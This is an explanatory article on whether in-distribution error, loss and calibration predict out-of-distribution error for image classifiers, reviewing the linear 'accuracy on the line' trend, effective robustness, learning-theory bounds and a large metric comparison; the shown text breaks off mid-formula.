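# Do in-distribution metrics predict out-of-distribution error, and does the answer depend on how hard the shift is?

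## The question and the quantities involved

Developers usually test a machine learning model on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but is not used in training. People then use the model on data from other sources, where it tends to do worse. Researchers have long asked how well the held-out result predicts the later one. A related question is whether the prediction gets weaker as the two kinds of data become more different.

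Suppose a classifier that detects tumour in patches of tissue on microscope slides was trained on slides from a few hospitals and scores 95% on held-out slides from the same hospitals. A new hospital, which stains and scans its slides a little differently, is about to start using it. The public dataset Camelyon17-WILDS closely resembles this case. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained a range of models on it and found that those with 95% accuracy at the known hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95% at a hospital absent from the training data. On several other datasets, they found the two accuracies tightly linked. The new hospital therefore can't judge from the 95% alone how accurate the classifier will be on its own slides.

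In this setting, a distribution is the process that generates the examples, both inputs and correct answers. In-distribution (ID) data are held-out data from the training distribution, here the known hospitals. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different distribution, here the new hospital. The difference between the two distributions is the distribution shift. An ID dataset and an OOD dataset for the same task make a dataset pair. The terms fit less neatly when developers fine-tune a model on slides after it has already been trained on a large general collection of images. Miller and colleagues reserve "ID" for the task-specific training data in that case, as does most of the literature.

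### Error, loss and calibration error

Error is the share of examples that a model misclassifies, and accuracy is one minus error. Neither accounts for the model's confidence. But most classifiers output a probability for each possible answer, and two further measures use these probabilities.

Loss here means negative log-likelihood, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer, averaged over all examples. An example adds about 0.11 to the total before averaging if the correct answer was given probability 0.9, and about 4.6 if it was given 0.01, so one confident mistake adds as much as about forty confident correct predictions. Loss can therefore rise while error falls, even on ID data. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, tracked a 110-layer network as it trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs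 in 100 classes. Late in training, its test error fell from 29% to 27% while its test loss rose.

Calibration is the match between confidence and success. If a model makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 of them should be right. Since confidence varies continuously, nobody can check this at every exact value, and the usual summary, the expected calibration error (ECE), sorts predictions into M bins by confidence and compares averages within each bin:

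ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here n is the number of predictions, |Bₘ| is the number in bin m, acc(Bₘ) is the share of those predictions that are correct, and conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence. Suppose a classifier with ten tissue classes makes 200 predictions, and we use three bins of equal width.

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Weight × gap |
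|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 20 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 60 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 120 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.060 |

The ECE is the sum of the last column, 0.095. With one bin instead of three, it would be 0.085, because the slight underconfidence in the lowest bin would cancel some of the overconfidence elsewhere. This dependence on the bins is a known weakness. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, note that it also makes ECE sensitive to small test sets. They therefore report the Brier score as well, which averages the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true labels and needs no bins. A model can also have a low ECE without being useful. For example, a model that guesses at random between two equally common classes, always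 with confidence 0.5, is perfectly calibrated.

Miller and colleagues plot accuracy on a probit scale, which stretches the ends of the range. A rise from 50% to 54% and a rise from 95% to 99% are both four points, but the second removes four fifths of the remaining errors. The probit scale reflects this difference by passing accuracy through the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, 95% becomes 1.64 and 99% becomes 2.33. The first rise then covers 0.10 units and the second covers 0.68. Miller and colleagues use this scale because a quantity confined between 0 and 1 can follow a straight line only over a limited range, and their plots of OOD against ID accuracy are much straighter on it.

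### Ranking, level and calibration under shift

Someone who asks whether the 95% "carries over" to the new hospital may be asking any of three questions. If they are choosing among several models, they may want to know whether the one with the best ID score will also be the best at the new hospital, which is a question about ranking. If they have already chosen a model, they probably want to know how many slides it will misread, which is a question about level. If they plan to pass every low-confidence slide to a pathologist, they need to know whether the model's confidence will still match its success rate.

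The ranking of models and their level of accuracy are different quantities, as two sets of invented accuracies illustrate. In the first set, the models rank in the same order on both datasets.

| Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 76% | 20 points |
| B | 94% | 72% | 22 points |
| C | 92% | 68% | 24 points |
| D | 90% | 64% | 26 points |

Among these models, the one with higher ID accuracy always has higher OOD accuracy too, but each model's ID accuracy differs from its OOD accuracy by at least 20 points.

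| Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 95.0% | 93.6% | 1.4 points |
| F | 94.8% | 94.2% | 0.6 points |
| G | 94.6% | 93.4% | 1.2 points |
| H | 94.4% | 94.0% | 0.4 points |

In-distribution accuracy predicts out-of-distribution accuracy to within 1.5 points here. It is useless for choosing between the models, but they perform so similarly that a bad choice loses little accuracy.

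Real results often look like the table for models A to D. Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, fine-tuned more than 31,000 image classifiers and scored them on 172 dataset pairs. Averaged over tasks, their nine model architectures rank the same on ID and OOD data, apart from ties and near-ties, but OOD error is 26 to 30 percentage points higher than ID error for each. Rankings on individual dataset pairs can be much less consistent than these averages. In a case closer to the hospital example, they report that DeiT, an image transformer, had 2.2% error on ID data from Camelyon17 and 15.6% on the OOD data, about seven times as high.

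Models' ranking and scores can also both stay nearly the same on new data. *ImageNet*, a large collection of labelled photographs, has long been the standard test of image classifiers. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) compares models' scores on ImageNet's original test images with their scores on newly collected ones. On one version of the new set, with an answer counted as right if the true label was among the model's top five guesses, the thirteen leading models each moved by at most one place in the ranking and lost between 0.5 and 1.0 points.

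A broader claim is that model rankings carry over to new datasets even though performance levels do not. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes ImageNot, a dataset built from noisy web data to resemble ImageNet only in size. Researchers trained the main architectures of the ImageNet era on it from scratch and got the same ranking as on ImageNet. The hospital has a finished model and cannot retrain it on new data, so this result bears on its problem only indirectly.

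A model can lose accuracy under shift and stay calibrated. If accuracy at the new hospital falls to 80% and confidence falls with it in every bin, the ECE remains zero, and the pathologist still gets the right slides to check. If average confidence stays at 95%, the ECE is at least 0.15. Good calibration on ID data does not obviously prevent this overconfidence. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight imaging tasks, including mammography and chest X-rays, and found that methods that improved calibration under shift often worsened ID calibration.

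### What a correlation can show

Studies of these questions usually score many models on a dataset pair and boil the result down to a correlation coefficient, so it matters which coefficient and what it leaves out. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Here xᵢ is the ID score of model i, yᵢ is its OOD score, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. Pearson's r runs from −1 (a perfect falling line) to 1 (a perfect rising line). Spearman's rank correlation applies the same formula after replacing each score with its rank, so it equals 1 whenever the two orders agree, however curved the relation. *Evaluation of surrogate measures of insulin sensitivity* (Rudvik and Månsson, 2018) gives a simulated example in which the order agrees perfectly but Pearson's r is only 0.78. That paper addresses a similar problem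 in diabetes research, namely how far a cheap measurement can stand in for an expensive one. Moving to the probit scale preserves the order of the scores, so it changes r but not Spearman's coefficient. R², the third common figure, is the share of the variation in OOD scores that a straight line fitted to the ID scores accounts for. With a single predictor it equals r squared, so it doesn't show whether the line rises or falls.

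For models A to D, r, Spearman's coefficient and R² all equal 1, even though ID accuracy was a very poor forecast of OOD accuracy. For models E to H, where the forecast was very good, r is −0.14, Spearman's coefficient is 0 and R² is 0.02. Bland and Altman (1986) described the same problem in medicine in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*. They compared two meters for measuring how fast people can breathe out. The correlation was 0.94, yet the two readings for one person could differ by as much as 80 litres a minute, too much for clinical use. They point out that correlation measures the strength of a relation, and that it is perfect when the points lie on any straight line, including one far from the line of equality.

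Bland and Altman also warn that correlation depends on the range of the sample. This matters a lot for machine learning studies, whose models may range from barely trained to the best available. Adding a fifth, much weaker model, with 70% ID accuracy and 68% OOD accuracy, to models E to H raises Pearson's r from −0.14 to more than 0.99 and Spearman's coefficient from 0 to 0.5. Yet ID accuracy ranks the four good models, presumably the only ones anybody would consider deploying, no better than before. Spearman's coefficient is the more robust of the two here, but simulations in *What can go wrong when observations are not independently and identically distributed* show that several outliers together inflate both.

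A high R² helps predict the level of out-of-distribution error only when somebody has already scored other models on labelled data from the new hospital. They can then fit a line to those results and use it to forecast the next model's error. Without such labels the line is unknown, and a line from another pair of hospitals may not fit. Wenzel and colleagues average correlations across their 172 dataset pairs, but they note that even if the average Pearson correlation were 1, each pair could still have its own slope and intercept. They also avoid pooling all the models into one plot, because a mixture of easy and hard dataset pairs can produce a strong trend that doesn't appear within any single pair.

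### Why theory leaves the matter open

Learning theory does have something to say about level. For a model f, a training distribution D and a new distribution D′, the classical guarantee has the form

|acc_D(f) − acc_D′(f)| ≤ d(D, D′)

where d is a distance between the distributions. With total variation distance the reasoning is short. The cases that a model gets right form a set of input–answer pairs, and its accuracy is the probability of that set. Total variation distance is the largest amount by which two distributions can differ in the probability of any set at all, so the two accuracies cannot differ by more than that.

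Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, put this into a more usable form. Their opening theorem bounds OOD error by the sum of the ID error, a distance between the two distributions of inputs, and a term for any difference in how the two domains label the same input. They find two faults with it. One cannot estimate that distance accurately from a finite sample of arbitrary distributions, and it is needlessly strict, since it covers every conceivable set of inputs and not just the sets on which a classifier of the relevant kind could go wrong. Their replacement looks only at pairs of classifiers from the class H that the developer is choosing from. It asks how often two such classifiers disagree on ID inputs, how often they disagree on OOD inputs, and how large the difference between those rates can get. Twice the largest difference is the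 HΔH-divergence, which unlabelled samples suffice to estimate when H is not too complex. Leaving aside a term for sampling error, the bound becomes

OOD error ≤ ID error + ½ d_HΔH + λ

where λ is the combined ID and OOD error of the single classifier in H that does best on both together. The proof goes by way of that classifier. A model's OOD error is at most the OOD error of the best joint classifier plus the rate at which the two disagree on OOD data. That rate exceeds their disagreement on ID data by at most half the divergence, and their disagreement on ID data is in turn no more than the sum of their ID errors. If λ is large, no classifier in H does well in both places and training on the old hospitals is a poor bet. To know λ, however, one needs labels from the new hospital, which are just what is missing.

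Suppose we knew that the distance d in the simpler bound was 0.3. A model with 95% ID accuracy would then have an OOD accuracy between 65% and 100%, and a model with 93% ID accuracy would have one between 63% and 100%, so either could be more accurate at the new hospital. The bound would hold whether the accuracies of a hundred models fell exactly on a line or were scattered anywhere within these limits. Miller and colleagues point out that such a bound narrows OOD accuracy to a small range only when d is small, in which case OOD accuracy must nearly equal ID accuracy. It cannot explain why the ID and OOD accuracies of models A to D are far apart but still predictable from one another.

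The band permitted by the bound widens as d grows, so models have more room to scatter under harder shifts. Whether they do scatter more depends on the models and the shift, so harder shifts are not necessarily less predictable. The only way to find out is to score a large number of models on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution data.

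## Plotting many models to see whether the two accuracies move together

Researchers usually train many models on one distribution, varying the architecture, training settings and amount of data, and score each model on an ID and an OOD test set. They then plot each model as a point, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical axis, both on the probit scale, and fit a straight line. If a shift did no harm, the points would lie along the diagonal. They usually lie below it, but ID accuracy can still predict OOD accuracy if the points lie close to another line instead of scattering widely.

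### The rebuilt test sets

For almost a decade, researchers had tuned image classifiers against the same test images from ImageNet and from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Some of the apparent progress might have been adaptation to those particular images, so Benjamin Recht and three colleagues built new test sets, following the original procedures as closely as they could. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) introduced a test set of 2,000 images, drawn from the same larger collection as the original and matching its mix of subjects within each class. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* added an ImageNet test set of 10,000 images. For this one, the researchers collected Flickr photos uploaded in a similar period and paid crowd workers to check which ones showed the right object.

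Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, but the order of the models hardly changed. Straight lines described the results well even without the probit scale (accuracies in percent):

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

Both slopes are above 1, which is evidence against the worry about overuse. If later models had only adapted to the old test images, their gains should have shrunk on new ones. Instead, each point gained on the old CIFAR-10 test corresponded to a gain of 1.69 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues concede that this check would not detect adaptation that lowered every model's accuracy on the new images by the same amount.

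Their published CIFAR-10 results also show how closely the two accuracies follow a line on the probit scale. The last column below comes from a line drawn through only the best and worst models in the table.

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Accuracy on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet | 98.4% | 95.5% | used to draw the line |
| Shake-Shake | 97.1% | 93.0% | 92.6% |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 90.2% |
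| ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 85.7% |
| VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 84.8% |
| cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 77.4% |
| Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | used to draw the line |

The line is off by half a point or less for the five models in between, which is within the sampling error of a 2,000-image test. Its slope is about 1.00 and its intercept about −0.44, so every model's accuracy drops by roughly the same amount in probit units. That drop equals 12.5 percentage points at 85.6% accuracy but only 2.9 points at 98.4%, which is why the slope on the ordinary scale is so steep.

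The change in accuracy on the new ImageNet test set depended on which photographs the team kept. They recorded the share of crowd workers who had matched each photograph to its class, and built three versions of the set. Average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test with the photographs workers picked most often, 3.2 points lower with photographs that at least 70% of workers had picked, and 11.8 points lower with photographs chosen to match the shares in the original test. In all three versions, the models' accuracies on the new and original tests followed a line. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a statistical bias in the matching. After they measured the shares again and corrected for the bias, only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. The correction doesn't change the models'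 scores on either test set, so the line stays the same.

### Effective robustness

Once there is a line, a high OOD accuracy no longer shows by itself that a model copes well with the shift, because it may only reflect a high ID accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The model with 76% is more accurate on the new data, but it lost 14 points where the other lost 5. They proposed to measure each model against the line:

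effective robustness = OOD accuracy − the OOD accuracy that the line predicts from ID accuracy

They fitted the line to 78 ordinary ImageNet models on a logit scale, which is very similar to the probit scale, and then compared it with 204 models under 213 test conditions. The line fitted almost perfectly on the rebuilt ImageNet test (R² = 1.00) and closely on ObjectNet, a collection of objects photographed in varied scenes (0.95), and one set of video frames (0.95). The fit was weaker on a second set of video frames, whose categories match ImageNet's badly (0.83). Most techniques advertised as making models robust left them on or near the line for these natural shifts. The main exceptions were some models trained on far more data, and they were only 1.1 to 2.1 points above the line on the rebuilt ImageNet test. A network trained on 300 million images was 0.23 points below it.

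A model's effective robustness can rise even when its accuracy falls. Miller and colleagues point out that mixing a classifier's answers with random guesses lifts it above the line. If the Wide ResNet in the table guessed at random among the ten classes half of the time, its accuracy would be about 53% on the original images and 50% on the new ones. The line predicts 35.5% on the new images for a model with 53% on the originals, so the degraded classifier would have an effective robustness of about 14 points. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy compared with the same model before the intervention. On a test of consistency across neighbouring video frames, models trained to resist tiny image changes designed to fool them had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but their relative robustness was −8.5 points, which means the training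 had made them less accurate on the shifted frames.

A single straight line doesn't always fit the relationship between the two accuracies. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that ResNet-50 had misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet score near chance on ImageNet-A, while for more accurate models each additional percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A. They therefore fitted two lines instead of one.

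Later studies still control for ID accuracy in this way. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests image classifiers under gradually increasing disturbances, reports that larger models keep more of their accuracy. But with ID accuracy held constant, the correlation between size and OOD accuracy in one family of models was −0.36, so size itself brought no extra robustness. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) does the same for language models. It removes the part of each OOD score that ID performance explains and then tests whether success on one OOD test correlates with success on another.

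### Three thousand models

Miller and colleagues asked how far the pattern extends beyond rebuilt test sets and convolutional networks, the standard image models of the time. They trained more than 3,000 models, including old methods such as nearest neighbours and random forests, and scored them and their unfinished versions about 100,000 times. Some of their results, all on the probit scale, were:

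| Training data | OOD data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a second rebuild | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, same classes from another source | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Same images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | Same images with altered brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, the rebuilt test | 219 | 0.996 |
| YCB-Objects, rendered household objects | New background textures | 39 | 0.975 |
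| FMoW, satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, pretrained models | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

FMoW and iWildCam are the datasets closest to deployment. In FMoW, models learn to recognise land use from satellite images taken between 2002 and 2013, and are tested OOD on images from 2016 to 2018. The OOD score is accuracy in the region of the world where the model is least accurate, generally Africa. In iWildCam, models learn to identify animals in photographs from 243 automatic cameras and are tested OOD on photographs from 48 others. The score is macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each species and gives every species equal weight. Many species have ten or fewer test photographs, which makes the scores imprecise, so some of the scatter behind the R² of 0.536 is probably measurement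 error.

Many changes to a model or its training altered its accuracy but left it on the same line. On CIFAR-10, the team varied the depth of a network from 18 to 101 layers and its learning rate from 0.00001 to 10. They also scored networks after each of 350 passes through the training data, and cut the training set from 50,000 images to as few as 1,000. In each case R² stayed at about 0.99. The same checks on FMoW gave similar results, with R² above 0.91 for accuracy on the worst region. A half-trained network thus has about the same OOD accuracy as other models with the same ID accuracy.

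Because such weak models widen the range of accuracies, the distance of models from the line is better evidence than R². Miller and colleagues conjecture that on shifts like these, every model trained in the ordinary way on the ID data alone falls within one percentage point of the line. The line would then predict a model's OOD accuracy well, but a one-point error is still enough to change the ranking of the top models. Two networks that scored 82.9% and 82.5% on the original ImageNet test both scored 72.2% on the rebuilt one.

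The pattern also depends on how one measures ID performance. An earlier version of iWildCam split photographs from the same cameras at random between training and ID testing. Because the cameras shoot in bursts, near-identical frames ended up in both sets. Miller and colleagues found a much weaker correlation with that version, where fine-tuned models had similarly high ID scores but varied widely on new cameras. Splitting the photographs by date removed most of the overlap and restored the trend. In Camelyon17, patches from the same slide went into both training and testing, and the points form a cloud, so a hospital has reason to check its own data for this overlap. Some artificial corruptions, such as added noise, also gave no clear line.

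Average accuracy may also follow a line when another score does not. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) studies provenance shift, in which the link between a data source and the correct label changes after training. It measures worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group a model handles worst. Across five training runs that differed only in their random seeds, worst-group accuracy before the shift was not strongly correlated with worst-group accuracy after it. A correlation is much harder to detect in five near-identical runs than in hundreds of varied models, because the runs' ID scores differ so little. But developers face a similar comparison when they choose among several finished runs.

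### Models that learned from other data

Most of these lines describe models trained only on the ID dataset. Miller and colleagues found that the effect of fine-tuning a pretrained model varies by dataset. On the CIFAR-10 rebuilds and FMoW, starting from an ImageNet model raised both accuracies but kept the models on the same line. On iWildCam, the fine-tuned models formed a different line, which depended on weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet shows objects from many viewpoints, which helps with a new wildlife camera but not with satellite images, all taken from overhead.

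Models that never train on the ID data can also lie off the line. Miller and colleagues tested ImageNet models on CIFAR-10 images without fine-tuning, counting only answers that corresponded to one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. These models lay above the line and closer to the diagonal. Since they had not been fitted to CIFAR-10, their smaller drop in accuracy suggests that part of the usual drop comes from patterns that models learn from the ID training set. Their accuracy was still lower on the rebuilt images, so those images also seem to be harder for current methods.

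CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, lies well above the ImageNet line on several shifts. The content of the training images seems to explain this better than their number. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) cites evidence that changing the size of a training set without changing its distribution affects accuracy but not effective robustness. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) compares CLIP models trained on natural images with others trained on renditions such as drawings. On test sets of sketches and artwork, the models trained on natural images had effective robustness much closer to that of an ordinary ImageNet model. Much of CLIP's advantage on such test sets therefore seems to come from training on similar pictures.

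"ID accuracy" is harder to define when models have different training data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) compares models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a large collection of Flickr images. Measuring ID accuracy on ImageNet and measuring it on YFCC led to contradictory conclusions about which models were more robust. The paper proposes predicting OOD accuracy from both ID scores at once. For the hospital, this means that a line fitted to classifiers trained from scratch may not apply to a fine-tuned one.

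### A Gaussian model of the line

The bounds in learning theory permit a line but give no reason to expect one. Recht and colleagues sketched a simple reason. Suppose each image has a difficulty, each model has a skill, and the chance of a correct answer is Φ(skill − difficulty), where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function. If difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance s², a model's accuracy on the whole test set is

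accuracy = Φ( (skill − m) / √(s² + 1) )

The probit scale inverts Φ, so accuracy on that scale is a linear function of skill for any test set of this kind, and accuracies on two such test sets are linear in each other. If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, the line moves down, its slope stays at 1, and every model still falls on it. The CIFAR-10 line above looks like this case. But the argument assumes that one number captures an image's difficulty for every model, which is close to assuming the result.

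Miller and colleagues start instead from a description of the data. There are two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, equally common. Each input x has d coordinates and equals yμ, where μ is the class mean, plus normal noise with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ answers with the sign of θ·x, so it is right when y(θ·x) is positive. That quantity is normally distributed with mean θ·μ and standard deviation ‖θ‖σ, which gives

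Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) = θ·μ / (‖θ‖σ)

The shift multiplies the class mean by α, multiplies the noise by γ, and moves the mean by a distance β in a random direction Δ, a vector of length 1. The new mean is αμ + βΔ and the new noise is γσ. Substituting these into the formula gives

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + (β/γσ) × (θ/‖θ‖)·Δ

The first term is a straight line through the origin with slope α/γ. The other term is the scatter, which is small when d is large. The squares of Δ's d coordinates sum to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√d in size. Because Δ is random and θ does not depend on it, the dot product (θ/‖θ‖)·Δ behaves like one such coordinate. The scatter is therefore of order β/√d for fixed γ and σ. More exactly, with probability at least 1 − δ, a model's distance from the line is at most (β/γσ) × √(2 ln(2/δ)/d).

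With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, the slope is 0.7, and the forecasts are as follows.

| ID accuracy | On the probit scale | Times 0.7 | OOD accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.90 | 81.5% | 8.5 points |
| 95% | 1.64 | 1.15 | 87.5% | 7.5 points |
| 99% | 2.33 | 1.63 | 94.8% | 4.2 points |

The best model loses the fewest points of accuracy, but its error rises about fivefold, from 1% to 5.2%, while the weakest model's error almost doubles. Miller and colleagues simulated this slope with d = 100,000, β = 0.5 and σ of about 0.03. With these values, the typical scatter is 0.05 probit units, or about one percentage point for the model with 95% ID accuracy. Nearest neighbours and random forests followed the same line in the simulation, although the proof covers only linear classifiers.

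Much of the result depends on Δ being independent of the models. If an adversary chooses the direction of the shift after seeing a classifier, the scatter term may be large. In another simulation, Miller and colleagues pointed the shift directly against one classifier and gave Δ a length of only 0.03 instead of 1. By the formula, that moves the classifier by about 0.47 probit units, roughly nine times the typical random scatter. At 95% ID accuracy, it would lower the forecast OOD accuracy from 87.5% to about 75%. Selecting test photographs because a certain network fails on them, as in ImageNet-A, is a milder form of choosing the shift adversarially. Pretraining data that contain information about Δ can also break independence, but in the model's favour. The derivation also requires noise that is equally strong in every direction, or at least keeps its shape under the shift.

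The formula also implies that whether a harder shift is less predictable depends on what makes it harder. Noisier data (a larger γ) lower the accuracy of every model that beats chance, but γ divides both the slope and the scatter, so the correlation on the probit scale stays the same. Shrinking the class mean (a smaller α) also lowers accuracy, but it flattens the line without changing the scatter, so the correlation weakens. Two shifts could therefore lower a model's accuracy by the same amount but differ in how well ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy.

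Other papers prove similar relations under different assumptions. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (2021) proves a linear relation between ID and OOD error for a simple kind of regression with more parameters than training examples, when the inputs change but their relation to the answers does not. *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization* (2022) extends such results to a broader class of linear models and to classification error. The hospital cannot learn from these proofs in advance whether its own shift satisfies the assumptions.

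### Similarity between models

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, explain the line without assuming anything about the shape of the data. They observe that image classifiers make similar mistakes. If a stronger model gets right nearly everything that a weaker one does, their correct answers are nearly nested. For example, if three models have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, the middle model might get everything the weakest gets plus another 10% of the images, and the strongest a further 10%. If the weakest scores 50% on new data and each of those extra groups makes up 12% of the new images, the accuracies become 50%, 62% and 74%, which lie on a line when plotted against the original accuracies.

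Nesting alone doesn't guarantee this. Mania and Sra give an example in which the middle model's extra group grows to 40% of the new data and the strongest model's extra group disappears. The accuracies are then 50%, 90% and 90%, and the middle model lies 20 points above the line through the other two. So they add a condition on the shift. For any three models, the images that some get right and others get wrong can be grouped by which models succeed, and each group's share of the data must not change too much between the old data and the new.

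They checked both conditions on 66 ImageNet models. The chance that a weaker model was right where a stronger one was wrong was below 9% for every pair of models and below 5% for 76% of pairs. Between the original test set and the rebuilt one, no pattern's share fell by more than 31% or rose by more than 38%, give or take less than one percentage point. They calculated that if shares changed by that much and exceptions to nesting were limited to 5%, a model with 70% accuracy could lie at most 8.4 points from the line through models with 60% and 80% accuracy. If the three models made their mistakes independently, a shift of the same size could put the middle one 16.3 points from the line.

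The real models fit better than this guarantee requires. The largest miss was 4.4 points for a straight line on the ordinary scale and 1.0 point on the probit scale. Mania and Sra suspect that the probit scale may work so well partly by luck, since two straight pieces on the ordinary scale fit almost equally well (R² of 0.997 against 0.998).

Their guarantee gets looser as the shift grows, but the size of the shift depends only on images that some models get right and others get wrong, not on how much accuracy falls. Images that all the models get right, or all get wrong, don't count because a change in their share moves every model's accuracy up or down equally. A new hospital could send many slides that every classifier gets wrong, and the line would only sit lower. The line would break if the new slides changed which classifiers are right when they disagree.

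Mania and Sra don't know why classifiers are so similar, but they name the training data and the type of model as possible causes. They guess that CLIP gets different images right than earlier models do. A model like that can land above or below the line even when the shift is small.

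## Choosing the metric: error, loss and calibration compared

Developers can compute error, loss and calibration error from the same held-out predictions. Most of the studies that found the linear trend measured accuracy, so they don't show whether another metric would have predicted OOD error better. Wenzel and colleagues compared the metrics on the same models and 172 dataset pairs.

### How the comparison worked

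The study covers 36 image datasets in ten tasks. Datasets within a task share their classes but differ in where the images come from. OfficeHome, for instance, shows everyday objects as art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs. In six of the tasks, the team fine-tuned models on each dataset and tested them on every other dataset in the same task, which makes 168 training-test pairs. The other four tasks, including Camelyon17, FMoW and iWildCam, have one fixed pair each.

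The models came from nine architectures that had already learned from ImageNet. Wenzel and colleagues varied the learning rate, the length of training, the image augmentation and the number of training images, and they trained either the whole network or only its last layer. For each of the more than 31,000 resulting networks, they computed six metrics:

- error
- loss
- ECE, with ten bins
- error under adversarial attack (small image changes designed to fool the model), at two strengths
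- demographic disparity, which here measures how differently a model treats two groups that an algorithm has picked out of the test data

They measured all six on ID and OOD images, and all but the adversarial errors on ID images with 17 kinds of artificial corruption.

To score a metric, they took one dataset pair at a time and computed Spearman's correlation between the models' ID values of the metric and their OOD errors. They then averaged within each task and across the ten tasks:

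score(A, B) = Σᵢ wᵢ × corr(A on IDᵢ, B on OODᵢ)

The weight wᵢ is 1 divided by ten times the number of pairs in the task. Without it, the 90 pairs from SVIRO, a set of simulated car interiors, would make up more than half of the average. The weighting also makes the single pair from Camelyon17 count as much as all 90 SVIRO pairs together, and four pairs account for 40% of the score.

Pooling the models from all pairs, which the team avoided, could have reversed the result. Suppose three models have ID errors of 5%, 6% and 7% on one dataset pair, and OOD errors of 20%, 19% and 18%. On a harder pair, their ID errors are 30%, 31% and 32%, and their OOD errors are 60%, 59% and 58%. Within each pair, OOD error falls as ID error rises, so Spearman's coefficient is −1 both times. But if we pool all six points, it rises to 0.54, because the harder pair has higher errors of both kinds.

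### Error predicts best

ID error had the highest average correlation with OOD error, about 0.49, and was the best ID metric in every task. If every pair had that correlation and the errors were roughly normally distributed, the model with the lower ID error would also have the lower OOD error in about two out of three comparisons. A correlation of this size is useful for choosing a model, but it is much weaker than the near-perfect linear relationships on the rebuilt ImageNet and CIFAR-10 tests.

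Loss was a weaker predictor and added little or nothing beyond ID error, probably because it mixes error with confidence. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues found in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) that loss closely follows error across ImageNet models. After they removed the part of loss that error explains, the remaining differences between types of model resembled their differences in ECE. So if a model's ID calibration is only weakly related to its OOD error, including confidence in the metric mostly adds noise.

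Error on artificially corrupted images predicted OOD error nearly as well as ID error did, with an average correlation of 0.44. Adversarial error was a weaker predictor. Many researchers have used such tests as stand-ins for real shifts, so Wenzel and colleagues checked whether they add any information to ID error.

To do so, they used a measure much like effective robustness. For each dataset pair, they fitted a straight line to predict OOD error from ID error, on the ordinary scale, and took each model's residual, its actual OOD error minus the predicted one. A metric's adjusted score is its average correlation with these residuals, so a metric scores well only if it helps identify models that do better or worse than expected from their ID error.

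Error on corrupted images had an adjusted score of just 0.01. It mostly repeats ID error, with which it has an average correlation of 0.68. For a single dataset pair, and with Pearson correlations, we can calculate how much such an overlap matters:

adjusted correlation = (r_MO − r_MI × r_IO) / √(1 − r_IO²)

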